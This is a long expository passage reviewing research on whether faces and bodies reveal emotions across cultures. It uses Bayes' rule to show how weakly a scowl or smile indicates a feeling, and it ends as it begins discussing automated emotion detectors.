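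Westerners usually call the gasping face fear. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) found that 56 per cent of Trobriand adolescents chose it as the angry face and 69 per cent as the face of someone making a threat. In a second study, they showed four faces to 58 other Trobriand adolescents and 58 adolescents in Madrid, and asked which person was about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78 per cent chose the gasp and 16 per cent the scowl. In Madrid the scowl was the most common answer, at 47 per cent.

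In the first study, the islanders also chose the gasp most often for fear, at 39 per cent, so they did not simply swap fear and anger. Crivelli and colleagues suggest that Kilivila emotion words are broader than English ones. They also compare the gasp with the wide-eyed, tongue-out faces that Maori performers make in the haka to intimidate an audience. A security guard who read such a face as fear could make a serious mistake.

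The photographs showed white Westerners holding a pose, which may have lowered the Trobriand scores. *Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society* (2017) avoided both problems by using photographs that Ekman had taken of Fore people making spontaneous expressions and had published as examples of basic emotions. Few of the Trobriand adolescents who saw them gave Ekman's labels, whether they answered in their own words or chose from a short list.

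Results from other small societies vary. In Burkina Faso, Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins found in 2008 that people chose the predicted emotion 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. The rate was 84 per cent for happiness but only 30 per cent for fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) describes two studies of the Hadza in Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception. The Hadza gather much of their food from the wild, so they are an important test for a theory about signals that evolved among hunter-gatherers.

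*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (2023) stresses that two independent teams challenged the universality claim. Their independence supports the newer results, but Barrett belonged to one team and Russell to the other, and both were already critics of basic emotion theory. Ekman also had a theory to defend when he analysed most of the earlier evidence. Heider and Rosch, unusually, found the opposite of what they expected.

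The studies give much stronger evidence that people everywhere can tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones than that they read anger, fear or disgust in the same faces. The Fore and Dani results are the main evidence that people in isolated societies can sometimes do more. But in that task a story described the situation, and Gendron and colleagues argue that listeners could use the story to choose a face. For example, a person who hears about a bad smell can look for a wrinkled nose without thinking of disgust as an emotion.

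### Faces that a computer assembles at random

All these experiments used faces that researchers had chosen. Rachael Jack and her colleagues at the University of Glasgow instead tested which movements viewers themselves associate with an emotion. In *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information*, Chen, Messinger and colleagues (2024) used a program that animates a realistic face. For each animation, the program picked a few of 41 action units at random, usually about three, and varied their timing and strength. Viewers labelled each animation as one of six emotions and rated its intensity, or chose "other". Sixty Western Europeans and 60 East Asians each judged 2,400 animations.

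If a viewer says "sad" more often when the brows come down, lowered brows are part of how she expects a sad face to look. The researchers worked out these expectations for each viewer and emotion, and separated the movements that identified an emotion from those that made it seem stronger.

A statistical model based on one culture's expectations was good at identifying happiness, surprise and sadness from the other's. Viewers in both cultures associated sadness with lowered brows and a raised chin. The model did badly for anger, where Western Europeans looked for a lowered lower lip (AU 16) and East Asians looked for a raised upper lip (AU 10). Yet both groups saw anger as more intense when the eyes were wide, the nose wrinkled and the mouth stretched open. Results for fear and disgust were also poorer across cultures.

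Western Europeans mainly read raised cheeks and lip corners as a sign of happiness. For East Asians, the same combination mainly made emotions seem stronger, and it did so for five of the six emotions, including sadness and fear.

The random method removes the researchers' assumptions about what an angry face looks like, but viewers still chose among six emotions that the researchers had picked. The face was also animated, so there was no real emotion to check their answers against. Chen and colleagues describe their results as viewers' expectations, and people could expect a movement that angry people seldom make.

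### Six million videos from 144 countries

Another way to compare cultures is to look at when people make particular faces. Doing this by hand would mean going through millions of hours of footage (Google Research, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, 2021). In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues instead used neural networks to analyze six million videos from 144 countries. The networks scored 16 kinds of facial expression and identified thousands of contexts, such as weddings and sporting competitions. The researchers then calculated which expressions were more common in which contexts.

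Each expression was associated with its own set of contexts, and these associations were about 70 per cent the same across 12 regions of the world. Keltner told Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley that this supports Darwin's theory that people everywhere express emotion in their faces.

The study supports similar use of facial expressions across regions. If expressions were arbitrary local conventions, like words, we would not expect the same face to appear in the same kinds of situation in distant regions. This evidence doesn't depend on people in each region agreeing on which emotion a photograph shows. It also fits the revised basic emotion theory, which predicts some similarity in expressions across cultures.

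The 70 per cent figure describes how similar the pattern is between regions, not how often people make a particular expression. Suppose that in every region 12 per cent of people at weddings make a certain face, compared with 8 per cent of people in other settings. The pattern would be identical in every region, even though 88 per cent of people at weddings did not make that face.

The study also cannot separate evolution from learning, because people who appear in online videos may have seen the same films and copied the same customs. Ekman went to New Guinea to avoid this problem.

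The study of videos from 144 countries also can't test what the people in them felt, because nobody asked them. A network that learns from human ratings of faces predicts which label the raters would give. If the raters mistake concentration for anger, the network will repeat the mistake in every country, and adding more videos won't correct it. A guest who smiles at a wedding may be delighted, or bored and polite, but the network would give both smiles the same score.

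The 2021 study also applied one set of labels to every region. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by collecting ratings in six countries. Several of the researchers work for Cowen's company, Hume AI. They asked 5,833 people to copy the expressions in 4,659 photographs, then rate what each expression meant using a list of 48 emotions and mental states in their own language. A neural network trained on the resulting 423,193 images found 28 dimensions of meaning, most of them much the same in all six countries. Because participants were copying photographs, the result again concerns what expressions mean to people, whereas Cowen's webcam study asked viewers what they felt.

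## How far a facial movement narrows down what someone feels

A manager who sees an employee scowl wants to know how likely the employee is to be angry. Most experiments on facial expression instead measure how likely angry people are to scowl. The two probabilities can be very different, just as very few tall people play professional basketball even though nearly all professional basketball players are tall.

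The manager wants p(anger | scowl), the probability of anger given a scowl, but the experiments measure p(scowl | anger). To calculate the first from the second, he also needs to know how often the employee is angry (the base rate) and how often she scowls when she isn't angry (the false-alarm rate). An emotion detector that infers anger from a scowl needs the same two rates.

### From the scowl back to the feeling

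Bayes' rule combines the three numbers. In words, the probability that a scowling person is angry is the number of angry scowls divided by the number of all scowls. In symbols:

p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / [p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) + p(scowl | no anger) × p(no anger)]

Suppose a camera records 10,000 moments of office life, and the person on screen is angry in 500 of them, or 5 per cent. If people show the full scowl in 13 per cent of angry moments, the average co-occurrence that Durán and Fernández-Dols found across six emotions, the camera records 65 angry scowls. If people also scowl in 2 per cent of the other 9,500 moments, that adds 190 scowls. Only 65 of the 255 scowls, about 25 per cent, then come from someone who is angry. If people scowl in 5 per cent of the moments when they aren't angry, the figure falls to about 12 per cent. The rates of anger and of scowling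 without anger are illustrative, not measured.

The scowl is still informative in this example, because it raises the probability of anger from 5 to 25 per cent. A manager guessing which of two employees was angry would do better to pick the one who was scowling. But if he confronted everyone who scowled, he would be wrong three times out of four. The absence of a scowl lowers the probability of anger only slightly, to 4.5 per cent with the lower false-alarm rate (435 of the 9,745 moments without a scowl).

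A detector could catch more of the angry moments by accepting a looser match, such as lowered brows alone. But people lower their brows for many reasons. If they did so in 40 per cent of angry moments and 20 per cent of others, fewer than 10 per cent of the flagged moments would be angry.

### Base rates and extra cues

Defenders of the inference can fairly reply that people usually have other information when they read a face. A manager who has just cancelled someone's leave has good reason to expect anger before seeing their expression. The table uses the same 13 per cent figure and shows how the probability that a scowling person is angry changes with the base rate of anger. These figures are also illustrative.

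| Moments that are angry | With 2% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 3% |
| 5% | 25% | 12% |
| 20% | 62% | 39% |
| 50% | 87% | 72% |

If people scowl 13 per cent of the time when angry and 2 per cent of the time when not, a scowl multiplies the odds of anger by 6.5, whatever they were beforehand. On an ordinary afternoon, when the odds might be 1 to 19, a scowl raises them to 6.5 to 19, which supports only a very weak judgement that the person is angry. In a quarrel, when the odds might already be even, the same scowl raises them to 6.5 to 1, which can justify a confident judgement.

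Rare states are much harder to detect. Barrett and colleagues mention that agents of the FBI and the US Transportation Security Administration learned to look for supposed facial signs of emotion in order to find terrorists. Suppose one passenger in 100,000 is planning an attack, and the expression officers look for appears on 13 per cent of attackers and 2 per cent of everyone else. Officers would then stop about 15,000 innocent passengers for each attacker they stopped.

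A second cue multiplies the odds again. If people raise their voices in 40 per cent of angry moments and 5 per cent of others, a raised voice multiplies the odds of anger by 8. Together with the scowl, it raises the probability of anger in the office from 5 per cent to 73 per cent. This supports Ekman's advice to wait until several kinds of response change together, and Keltner and Cordaro's expectation that the face, voice and body are more reliable in combination.

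The multiplication assumes that, apart from anger, nothing makes the two cues occur together. Someone on a bad phone line may scowl and raise her voice because she can't hear. If 20 per cent of people who scowl without being angry also raise their voices, the probability of anger is 41 per cent instead of 73. The false-alarm rate may also rise with the base rate. A tense meeting has more angry people, but also more people who are worried or struggling to follow, and they may scowl too.

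### Scowls without anger

Few researchers have measured how often a facial movement appears when the predicted emotion is absent. Because most published studies don't report this, Barrett and colleagues could not give an overall figure for specificity. An experimenter who provokes anger and counts scowls, for example, doesn't learn how often the same people scowl when they aren't angry, such as while filling out a tax form.

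Most of the evidence on scowls without anger concerns brow lowering during mental effort. According to *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*, the muscle that lowers the brow also responds when people make errors. The review suggests that its response to demanding tasks may reflect anxiety about their difficulty or the cost of the effort itself. If so, some of these frowns do accompany an unpleasant feeling, and an observer would be right to infer displeasure but wrong to infer anger.

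Researchers who test how easy software is to use have made the opposite inference from the same face. They commonly take an angry face as a sign of high mental load and a neutral or happy one as a sign of low load, according to *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, a 2026 review. They usually compare moments within the same participant, which at least allows for people who always look cross. If a clerk frowns at a badly designed form, one program could classify the clerk as overloaded and another as angry.

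People also lower their brows to communicate. Some of the many confused and concentrating faces that Rozin and Cohen's students saw in one another were probably signals to other people, according to *Confusion, concentration, and other emotions of interest*. A listener might frown to get a speaker to explain something again. In a more mundane example from Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*, a diner squints at the menu because he has forgotten his reading glasses.

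Raised brows are similarly ambiguous. They are part of the proposed expressions of surprise, fear and awe, but the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt described people in many societies briefly raising them to greet someone, flirt or give thanks. Samoans also raise them to say yes. Barrett and colleagues point out that Eibl-Eibesfeldt did not code the movements systematically.

These observations show that false alarms happen, but they do not provide a rate for Bayes' rule. They also provide little evidence about the complete scowl. Someone who is concentrating may lower her brows without widening her eyes or tightening her lips. If so, the complete scowl would be more specific to anger than the lowered brow alone.

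### Smiles that reach the eyes

Researchers have studied specificity most closely in the Duchenne smile, in which the cheeks rise. According to Ekman and his colleagues, the raised cheeks distinguish a smile of enjoyment from a polite or miserable one. In *The Duchenne smile* (1990), they reported that this smile occurred more often during pleasant films than unpleasant ones and was associated with reports of positive emotion, while other smiles did not show these patterns.

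Even small children can make a Duchenne smile when they are disappointed. The psychologist Pamela Cole promised preschoolers a present for finishing a task, then gave them a wrapped package containing something like broken sunglasses. The children raised their lip corners and cheeks and thanked the adult, but many looked down, slumped and made negative remarks about the gift. Barrett and colleagues also cite evidence that adults often make Duchenne smiles to show friendliness or submission.

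Many adults can produce a Duchenne smile, in which the cheeks rise along with the corners of the mouth, at will. In research described in The Psychologist, people did so while imagining emotional scenes, but this doesn't show how easily they could do it while feeling something unpleasant. In a 2009 experiment, Eva Krumhuber and Antony Manstead compared the smiles of 32 people as they watched something amusing and as they pretended to be amused. Duchenne smiles were about equally common in both conditions. They were also broader than other smiles, which suggested that the cheeks might rise just because people were smiling broadly.

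Girard, Shandar and colleagues tested this explanation in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile* (2019), using 751 smiles from 136 people. The participants heard a joke, loudly sang a rhyming song they improvised, sat near a dartboard while someone threw darts at it, and held one hand in ice water. After each task they rated how happy, joyful or amused they had felt. Expert coders scored the strength of both movements in every frame of the most emotional 15 seconds or so.

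Raised cheeks correlated weakly with amusement (.21), as did the strength of the smile at the mouth (.28), but the two movements correlated much more strongly with each other (.64). When Girard and colleagues compared smiles that were equally strong at the mouth, the link between raised cheeks and amusement shrank by 64 per cent. Among strong smiles, those with higher cheeks still went with somewhat more amusement.

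This is strong evidence against treating cheek movement as a test of sincerity, though participants gave only one rating per task and many smiled several times during a task. The analysis left out the moments when people did not smile, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate for smiling.

Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2021) asked other people to judge the same recordings. Raised cheeks predicted how happy a person looked to these observers better than how happy the person had reported feeling. A program trained on the observers' labels would therefore give the cheeks too much weight when inferring how happy someone feels.

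Some psychologists still defend the Duchenne smile as a reliable sign of positive emotion. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* replied to one such argument that no single empirical article unanimously supports the claim that these smiles indicate only felt happiness. That standard is demanding, because a smile can be useful evidence of happiness even if it sometimes occurs without it. The 1990 comparison of pleasant and unpleasant films and the weak correlations in the 2019 study both suggest that a Duchenne smile makes happiness more likely, but by less than its reputation implies.

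### How actors portray anger

To measure how much expressions overlap, researchers need many examples of each emotion, with the same set of movements recorded for every example. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who gave actors detailed scenes to play and photographed them as they developed the part. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into the biker's gleaming Harley.

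After removing pictures in which hands covered the face or the head tilted too far, the researchers had 604 photographs of 155 actors. In the United States, 839 online participants read the scenes without seeing the photographs. Each rated about 30 scenes, judging whether the character felt each of 13 emotions and how strongly, from 1 to 4. The researchers assigned every scene to the emotion with the highest typical rating. This gave 128 scenes of anger, 94 of fear, 64 of happiness and only two of awe. Three certified coders then recorded the action units in the photographs.

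Le Mau and colleagues scored how closely each pose matched the predicted configuration by doubling the number of action units the two shared and dividing by the total number in both. If a scowl and a pose each have four action units and share two, the score is .50. The typical score was below .40 for nine of the 13 emotions, including anger. It was .44 for fear and surprise, .50 for happiness and .63 for awe, although the awe score is based on two photographs. The match was no better when they analyzed only 444 emotionally intense scenes, which is evidence against the idea that the expected face appears once the emotion is strong enough.

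The actors scowled in about 30 per cent of the anger scenes, but about half of all their scowls came from other scenes. Le Mau and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of 50 per cent, but that figure depends on how many anger scenes the books contain. Anger made up 21 per cent of the scenes, far more than one would expect in an office. Bayes' rule instead uses the false-alarm rate, the share of other scenes in which the actors scowled. They scowled in about 38 of the 128 anger scenes and about 38 of the other 476, so the false-alarm rate was about 8 per cent. With those rates, and anger in 5 per cent of moments, a scowl would indicate anger only about 16 per cent of the time.

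The actors' scowls did carry some information. If the actors had scowled at random, 79 per cent of the scowls would have come from scenes about something else. The paper compares its rates with a chance level of 11 per cent, or one in nine, which makes the configurations look less specific than they were. The other configurations did worse than the scowl. Averaged over the nine the researchers could test, 58 per cent of matching poses came from a scene about a different emotion. This rose to 77 per cent among the intense scenes, perhaps because those scenes involved several emotions at once.

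Le Mau and colleagues also used a program to group the scenes by their ratings, without using the 13 emotion categories. The faces in one group shared raised cheeks, tightened lids and a smile, although the scenes involved happiness, interest, pride and surprise. Many groups had more consistent faces than the standard emotions did, which the researchers take as a sign that expressions vary with the situation. This is weak evidence, because they chose the number of groups that made the faces most consistent, and ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four photographs.

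In a further test, 842 people rated the faces alone and 845 rated each face together with its scene. The second group's ratings followed the scene more closely than the face, with typical correlations of .84 for the scene and .66 for the face. The scene contributed more than the face for every emotion except anger.

The study used posed photographs, which limits what it can show about real feelings. Nobody recorded what the actors felt, and a good actor may avoid the obvious face for a scene or exaggerate it so that readers will understand. A still picture also loses the speed and order of the movements, and the coders could not score the head and eye positions associated with pride and shame. Coders agreed less about the faces for fear and sadness than about most others, which may have lowered the scores for those two emotions. Barrett, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University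 that the scenes contained no emotion words, but according to the paper, some did.

### Specificity among pleasant feelings

Manokara and colleagues made a newer measurement, using clips of the Dutch speakers describing 22 positive emotions. They compared how often each movement accompanied one emotion with how often it appeared in all the clips, so that movements people make constantly would not look distinctive. Raised cheeks appeared in 90 per cent of the clips about amusement, 28 per cent more often than in the clips as a whole. Each emotion contributed a nearly equal number of clips, so about 4.5 per cent of the clips were about amusement. Seeing raised cheeks would increase the probability that a clip was about amusement to just under 6 per cent.

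Distinguishing one pleasant feeling from 21 others is hard, and Manokara and colleagues expect larger differences between positive and negative emotions. They cite an analysis of posed basic emotions in which frowning was three times as likely in anger as in the other emotions. At that ratio, if seven posed emotions were equally common, about one frowning face in three would be angry. Their own recordings include no negative emotions, and their analysis left out the lowered brow, so we can't tell from them how specific a spontaneous scowl is.

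## What posture, movement and context add

People seldom see a face on its own. A manager who notices a colleague's scowl can also see whether she is leaning towards him or slumped in her chair, and he knows that he has just brought her deadline forward. Her posture and the situation might give him information that her face doesn't. Psychologists know much less about how bodies express emotion than about how faces do. *Affective Body Expression Perception and Recognition* (Kleinsmith and Bianchi-Berthouze, 2013) cites a 2009 estimate that 95 per cent of studies of human emotion had used faces, with whole bodies the rarest subject.

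In the 1960s Ekman and Friesen suggested that the face shows which emotion a person feels and the body mostly shows how intense it is. They soon said that bodily acts, such as hand movements, might be an exception. If their original suggestion was right, a colleague's posture could help the manager tell fury from annoyance but not anger from fear.

### Recording a moving body

Researchers distinguish the form of a body from its movement. Form includes the lean of the trunk, the angle of the head and how much space the limbs take up. Movement includes the speed, size and smoothness of a gesture, and the way someone walks. Because people do different things when they feel different emotions, experimenters often keep the action the same and vary only how it is done. In one study, people knocking on a door raised their arms at least 17 degrees higher when acting angry than when acting other emotions.

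Researchers use point-light displays to study movement without form. An actor wears small lights or reflective patches on the joints, and the viewer sees only those dots moving against a dark background. From the dots alone, viewers can tell whether a walker is a man or a woman and judge the weight of a box from the way someone lifts it. They also tend to associate fast, jerky arm movements with anger or happiness and slow, smooth ones with sadness.

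In *Emotion perception from dynamic and static body expressions*, Atkinson, Dittrich and colleagues (2004) filmed ten actors with covered faces portraying anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness at three levels of exaggeration. They made two versions of the 150 recordings, ordinary clips and point-light clips, which show the body only as dots. Viewers could readily identify the emotions in both, though less well from the dots. Exaggeration made every emotion easier to recognise except sadness, perhaps because sad people move less.

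In a follow-up, *Evidence for distinct contributions of form and motion information*, Atkinson, Tunstall and Dittrich showed 32 students some of these clips upside down, backwards, or both. The students did worse, but still scored above the 17 per cent expected from guessing among six answers. Turning a clip upside down disrupts the arrangement of the body more than its speed and rhythm, so speed and rhythm must carry some of the information. Playing the clips backwards reduced recognition of fear the most, as one would expect if frightened actors mostly shrink away, since in reverse they would appear to step forward.

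### What actors do with their bodies

These experiments test what viewers recognise. To learn which movements go with which emotion, researchers have mostly coded the postures and movements of actors. *Bodily expression of emotion* (Wallbott, 1998) analysed 224 clips of 12 professional actors playing scenes about 14 emotions, including boredom, shame, terror and two kinds of anger. Some postures and movements seemed specific to an emotion, but differences in movement partly reflected how activated a person is in each emotion, much as Ekman and Friesen had suggested. The actors also had pronounced personal habits of posture and movement.

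Dael, Mortillaro and Scherer (2012), in *Emotion expression in body action and posture*, used existing recordings of ten actors, who each portrayed 12 emotions while speaking a meaningless sentence. The researchers coded 49 kinds of posture and movement, condensed them into 16 dimensions, and used those to sort the 120 clips by emotion. They sorted 55 per cent correctly, almost the same as the 54 per cent in Wallbott's study. Guessing would be expected to get 8 per cent. Accuracy was highest for elated joy (90 per cent) and lowest for sadness and irritation (30 per cent each).

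Those figures overstate how well emotion can be read from strangers' bodies, because the procedure was sorting the same clips the researchers had used to set it up. On other clips, its accuracy ranged from 10 to 60 per cent. Raters had also chosen the clips in advance for being believable and easy to recognise.

A second analysis put the clips into 12 groups with similar movements. The table shows six of them, covering about half the clips.

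| Movement or posture | Clips in the group |
|---|---|
| Leaning or moving forward | 10 hot anger |
| Touching and fidgeting, with movements that stop halfway | 10 amusement, 3 others |
| Both arms moving up and down repeatedly | 7 elated joy, 4 pride |
| Both hands in the pockets | 6 sadness, 5 relief |
| Both arms moving together, with bending knees | 6 panic fear, 3 elated joy, 1 other |
| Arms at the sides, trunk leaning forward, one arm gesturing | 3 interest, 3 irritation |

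Hot anger had the most distinctive body movement. All ten actors portraying it leaned or moved forward, and no other emotion fell into that group. Irritation, which is probably far more common than rage in an office, had no pattern of its own and shared one of its postures with interest. Hands in the pockets went with sadness and relief almost equally. Actors portraying amusement did a lot of touching and fidgeting, although Ekman and Friesen had associated such movements with discomfort. The analysis used the emotion labels as well as the movements to form the groups, so the groups probably look more specific to each emotion than they would if based on movement alone.

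Dael and colleagues concluded that fixed affect programs do not drive most bodily movement, and that Scherer's appraisal theory fits better. On that theory, an angry person who feels able to remove an obstacle moves towards it, while a frightened person moves away. Dael and colleagues acknowledged that their support for the theory is indirect, because the clips differed by emotion and not by how the actors evaluated events.

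Viewers can also recognise the same emotion in more than one pose, as *Postural Communication of Emotion* (Lopez, Reschke and colleagues, 2017) found for five emotions. This counts against the idea that an emotion such as anger has a single posture, though the poses could still fit Ekman's idea of expression families if they shared a theme.

Some people outside the West recognise some of these poses too. Witkower, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Face Value*, showed photographs of posed bodies with blurred faces to 113 Mayangna adults, who live in a forest reserve in Nicaragua. When asked to pick the sad, angry or frightened person from four photographs, 86 per cent chose the predicted body for sadness, 73 per cent for anger and 47 per cent for fear, where guessing would give 25 per cent. All three emotions are unpleasant, so participants must have recognised more than whether the person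 felt good or bad. However, 40 per cent chose the sad body for fear, and among the 30 most isolated participants, as many chose the sad body for fear as the frightened one.

In an earlier study, 16 Kreung villagers in Cambodia could identify anger from point-light displays but did no better than chance with fear and sadness. Witkower and colleagues point out that dots at the joints cannot show whether the hands are fists or open palms, so an attack and a defence can look identical.

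The body seems to matter most for emotions that the face conveys poorly. App, McIntosh and colleagues asked people to convey 11 emotions without words (*Nonverbal Channel Use in Communication of Emotion*, 2011). Participants preferred the face for anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, touch for love and sympathy, and the body for embarrassment, guilt, pride and shame.

### Pride and shame after a judo match

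The best-known evidence from outside the theatre also concerns pride and shame. In *The spontaneous expression of pride and shame* (2008), Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto coded photographs of judo fighters taken just after their matches at the Athens Olympics and Paralympics. They looked for a pride display that Tracy and Witkower (2026), in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, describe as an expanded, upright posture, a head tilted back by about 20 degrees and a small smile, with the hands on the hips or the fists raised. Viewers in North America recognise this display 80 to 90 per cent of the time, but only if they can see the expanded posture or at least the tilt of the head.

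Sighted winners from 36 nations were much more likely than losers to show each part of the display. Blind winners showed several parts of it more often than blind losers, and the same was true among athletes blind from birth. National Geographic's *Blind Olympic athletes show the universal nature of pride and shame* gives a total of 108 athletes, of whom 12 were blind from birth and 41 lost their sight later. Jarrett (2008), in *Worldwide, pride and shame are expressed in the same way*, gives a total of 140, but on either count the group blind from birth was small.

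In most cultures, athletes who lost slumped in ways that Tracy and Matsumoto associate with shame. Sighted athletes from individualistic countries, mainly in North America and western Eurasia, slumped less. Athletes blind from birth slumped after losing whatever their culture, so Tracy and Matsumoto suggest that some sighted athletes inhibit the display. That would be a display rule in Ekman's sense.

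The study is good evidence that people can make a victory pose without having seen one. It is weaker evidence about feelings, because it compared winning with losing, not pride with other emotions. A winner may be proud, overjoyed or relieved, and the actors Dael and colleagues studied pumped their arms to portray both joy and pride. A fighter who has just lost may have been thrown on his back, and could slump from exhaustion. The Spanish judo winners Crivelli and colleagues filmed often lowered their heads, although the pride display includes a raised head.

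Winners' displays of pride can also depend on whom they have beaten. Tracy and Witkower describe a comparison of American and Chinese gold medallists, who showed similar pride at the Olympics after beating foreigners. The Chinese athletes showed less after beating compatriots in national competitions. Tracy and Witkower infer that they were just as proud but held back to preserve harmony. That is plausible, but someone who beats a teammate may also feel less proud, and only the athletes could say whether they felt less pride or hid it.

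In a 2019 review, Witkower and Tracy listed eight emotions that people show and recognise through the body: pride, shame, joy, sadness, embarrassment, anger, fear and disgust. Most of the evidence still concerned poses and recognition. Kleinsmith and Bianchi-Berthouze tried to capture unposed postures by recording people playing sports games on a Nintendo Wii, then asking observers to label how the players looked just after winning or losing a point. Players labelled defeated or concentrating had slumped shoulders and lowered arms, while those labelled frustrated or triumphant had straight shoulders and raised arms.

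In that study, posture distinguished energetic states from subdued ones more easily than pleasant states from unpleasant ones. Other researchers have found similar results with walking styles, where observers agree more about how aroused a person looks than about how pleasant the person's feelings are. This limitation is awkward for an employer, since frustration and triumph call for different responses.

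### Tennis players and the faces of strangers

At moments of intense emotion, bodies can be more informative than faces. In an experiment published in 2012, Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov showed viewers photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. Viewers saw the face alone, the body alone or both, and rated how positive or negative the player's feelings were. Those who saw the body, with or without the face, could tell winners from losers, but those who saw only the face could not.

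People who viewed the whole pictures nevertheless saw pleasure or distress in the faces. Aviezer and his colleagues then put winners' faces on losers' bodies and the reverse. The same face looked positive on a winner's body and negative on a loser's. When people tried to copy the faces, their expressions also shifted towards the emotion of the body.

This result counts against one defence of basic emotion theory. Ekman could attribute a blank face to an emotion too weak to show, but these players were reacting strongly and their faces were still ambiguous. A defender could reply that a still photograph catches a single instant, often one of physical effort, and that a clearer smile or grimace may have followed. The experiment also measured only whether viewers could tell good feelings from bad. Nobody asked the players what they felt, though they presumably preferred winning points to losing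 them.

The body also affects how people read less intense faces. In an earlier experiment by Aviezer and others, most viewers called a standard disgusted face angry when it appeared on a body with a raised fist. When de Gelder and her colleagues combined angry and frightened faces with bodies showing the other emotion, viewers' judgements of the face shifted towards the emotion shown by the body.

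De Gelder (2006), in *Towards the neurobiology of emotional body language*, explains why the body might have this influence. A frightened face shows fear but not what the person will do, while the body of someone running for cover shows both. On this reading, the body is itself a signal of emotion, and cropping a picture to the face removes the more informative part.

Viewers may instead use the body as a clue to the situation. A clenched fist and a straight back suggest that the player has won the point, and viewers then assume that he is pleased, as they would if someone had told them the score. In 1996, James Carroll and James Russell showed that knowing the situation can strongly affect how people judge emotion, even when they see only a face. Participants heard what had happened to someone and then saw a photograph of the person's face, chosen to suggest a different emotion. In all 22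 combinations tested, the situation determined the answer. Participants judged a person with a standard angry face to be afraid if the situation was frightening, and a person with a frightened face to be in pain if the situation was painful.

Participants who followed the story may have been reasoning correctly. Suppose a story makes fear nine times as likely as anger, and people scowl three times as often when angry as when afraid. Bayes' rule multiplies odds of 9 to 1 by 1 to 3, so fear is still three times as likely as anger after the observer sees a scowl. If faces are as loosely tied to feelings as the production studies suggest, a sensible observer should give a clear situation more weight than the face.

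The Mayangna experiment favours the view that the body signals emotion, because participants told three unpleasant emotions apart without being given a story. But they could have recognised the actions in the photographs, such as shielding oneself, and inferred the emotion from those. It is hard to separate these explanations using photographs of winners and losers, because the same event produces both the feeling and the gesture. A better test would keep the event the same and vary the feeling. For example, researchers could test whether viewers can distinguish winners who say they are delighted from winners who say they played badly by looking at their bodies.

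A manager who has just announced a new deadline learns little from his colleagues' posture if it mainly reveals what has just happened. If posture also reflects how each person feels about the event, it could help him tell which colleagues mind.

### Other reasons to slump

People use their bodies for more tasks than their faces, and most of those tasks have nothing to do with emotion. A person may lean forward to read small print, cross her arms because the room is cold, or sit a certain way because of the chair. People with chronic pain move stiffly and protect the part that hurts, which clinicians call guarding. Kleinsmith and Bianchi-Berthouze note that therapists treat guarding as a sign of emotional conflict, but an observer who doesn't know about the pain could easily mistake it for hostility or nervousness.

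The activity also changes how an emotion appears. Musicians who tried to convey happiness or fear moved differently depending on the instrument. In several studies of posture, happy people raised their arms, but in a study of walking their arms stayed down. Wallbott's actors differed in their habits even though they followed the same scenarios, and someone who always slouches will look dejected to a stranger whatever their mood.

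Posture may still be useful despite these influences. As with faces, an observer can learn more by comparing a person with her own usual behaviour than with an actor. But researchers have seldom measured how often people slump, fidget or lean forward in each felt state, and few have recorded people's bodies while also asking what they felt. Without those rates, nobody can calculate how far a slumped posture should raise the probability that someone is sad, even as roughly as was possible for scowls.

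### Software that analyses bodies and scenes

Programs that infer emotion from bodies have mostly learned from performances. Many early ones used dance. One of these, built to recognise four emotions, did worse than chance on fear, which it usually classified as anger. A program that analysed acted styles of walking did best on arousal and dominance and worst on pleasantness, as the human observers did. Another used the posture and movement of children playing chess with a robot to estimate how engaged they were, and did better than the average human judge.

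Kleinsmith and Bianchi-Berthouze point out that developers often test a program against the emotion an actor intended or against the judgments of human observers. As with faces, matching either one doesn't show what anyone felt. They later moved from acted postures to real ones from people playing video games, but the labels still came from observers.

*Teaching AI to Feel* (Tütüncü, Lemus and colleagues, 2025) describes an art installation in which visitors supply the emotion labels by acting out emotions with their whole bodies, perhaps crouching slowly for sadness or leaping for joy. The system tracks 17 points on each body, analyses the size, speed and frequency of movements and the distance between people, and then interprets how the visitors move freely. This avoids imposing one list of gestures on everyone. But the examples are deliberate portrayals, and a visitor who is sad in everyday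 life may just sit still. The tracking points also stop at the wrists, so the system, like a viewer of point-light displays, cannot tell a fist from an open palm.

Other programs analyse the scene. Ronak Kosti and colleagues created EMOTIC, a collection of photographs of people in everyday settings, in which human raters labelled each person with any of 26 emotional states. A program trained on both the person and the whole picture matched the raters' labels better than one trained on either alone. This result would be expected if the raters also used the setting, as Carroll and Russell's participants did.

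A scene gives software something like a base rate for emotions, since people at a birthday party are usually happier than people in a hospital waiting room. A guess based on the scene will often be right, but it describes the typical guest. If one guest has just had bad news and is smiling politely, the party, her smile and the raters' labels all suggest happiness. Adding more of the scene would make the program more confident that she is happy, but no better at detecting her unhappiness.

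## What automated emotion detectors learn, and how accurate they are

An emotion detector that analyses a video call first finds the face in each frame. It crops the picture to the face, and usually rotates and resizes it so that the eyes and mouth are in roughly the same place in every image. Cropping removes the person's hands, posture and whatever she is looking at, so the detector doesn't use them unless the developer has added another program to analyse them.

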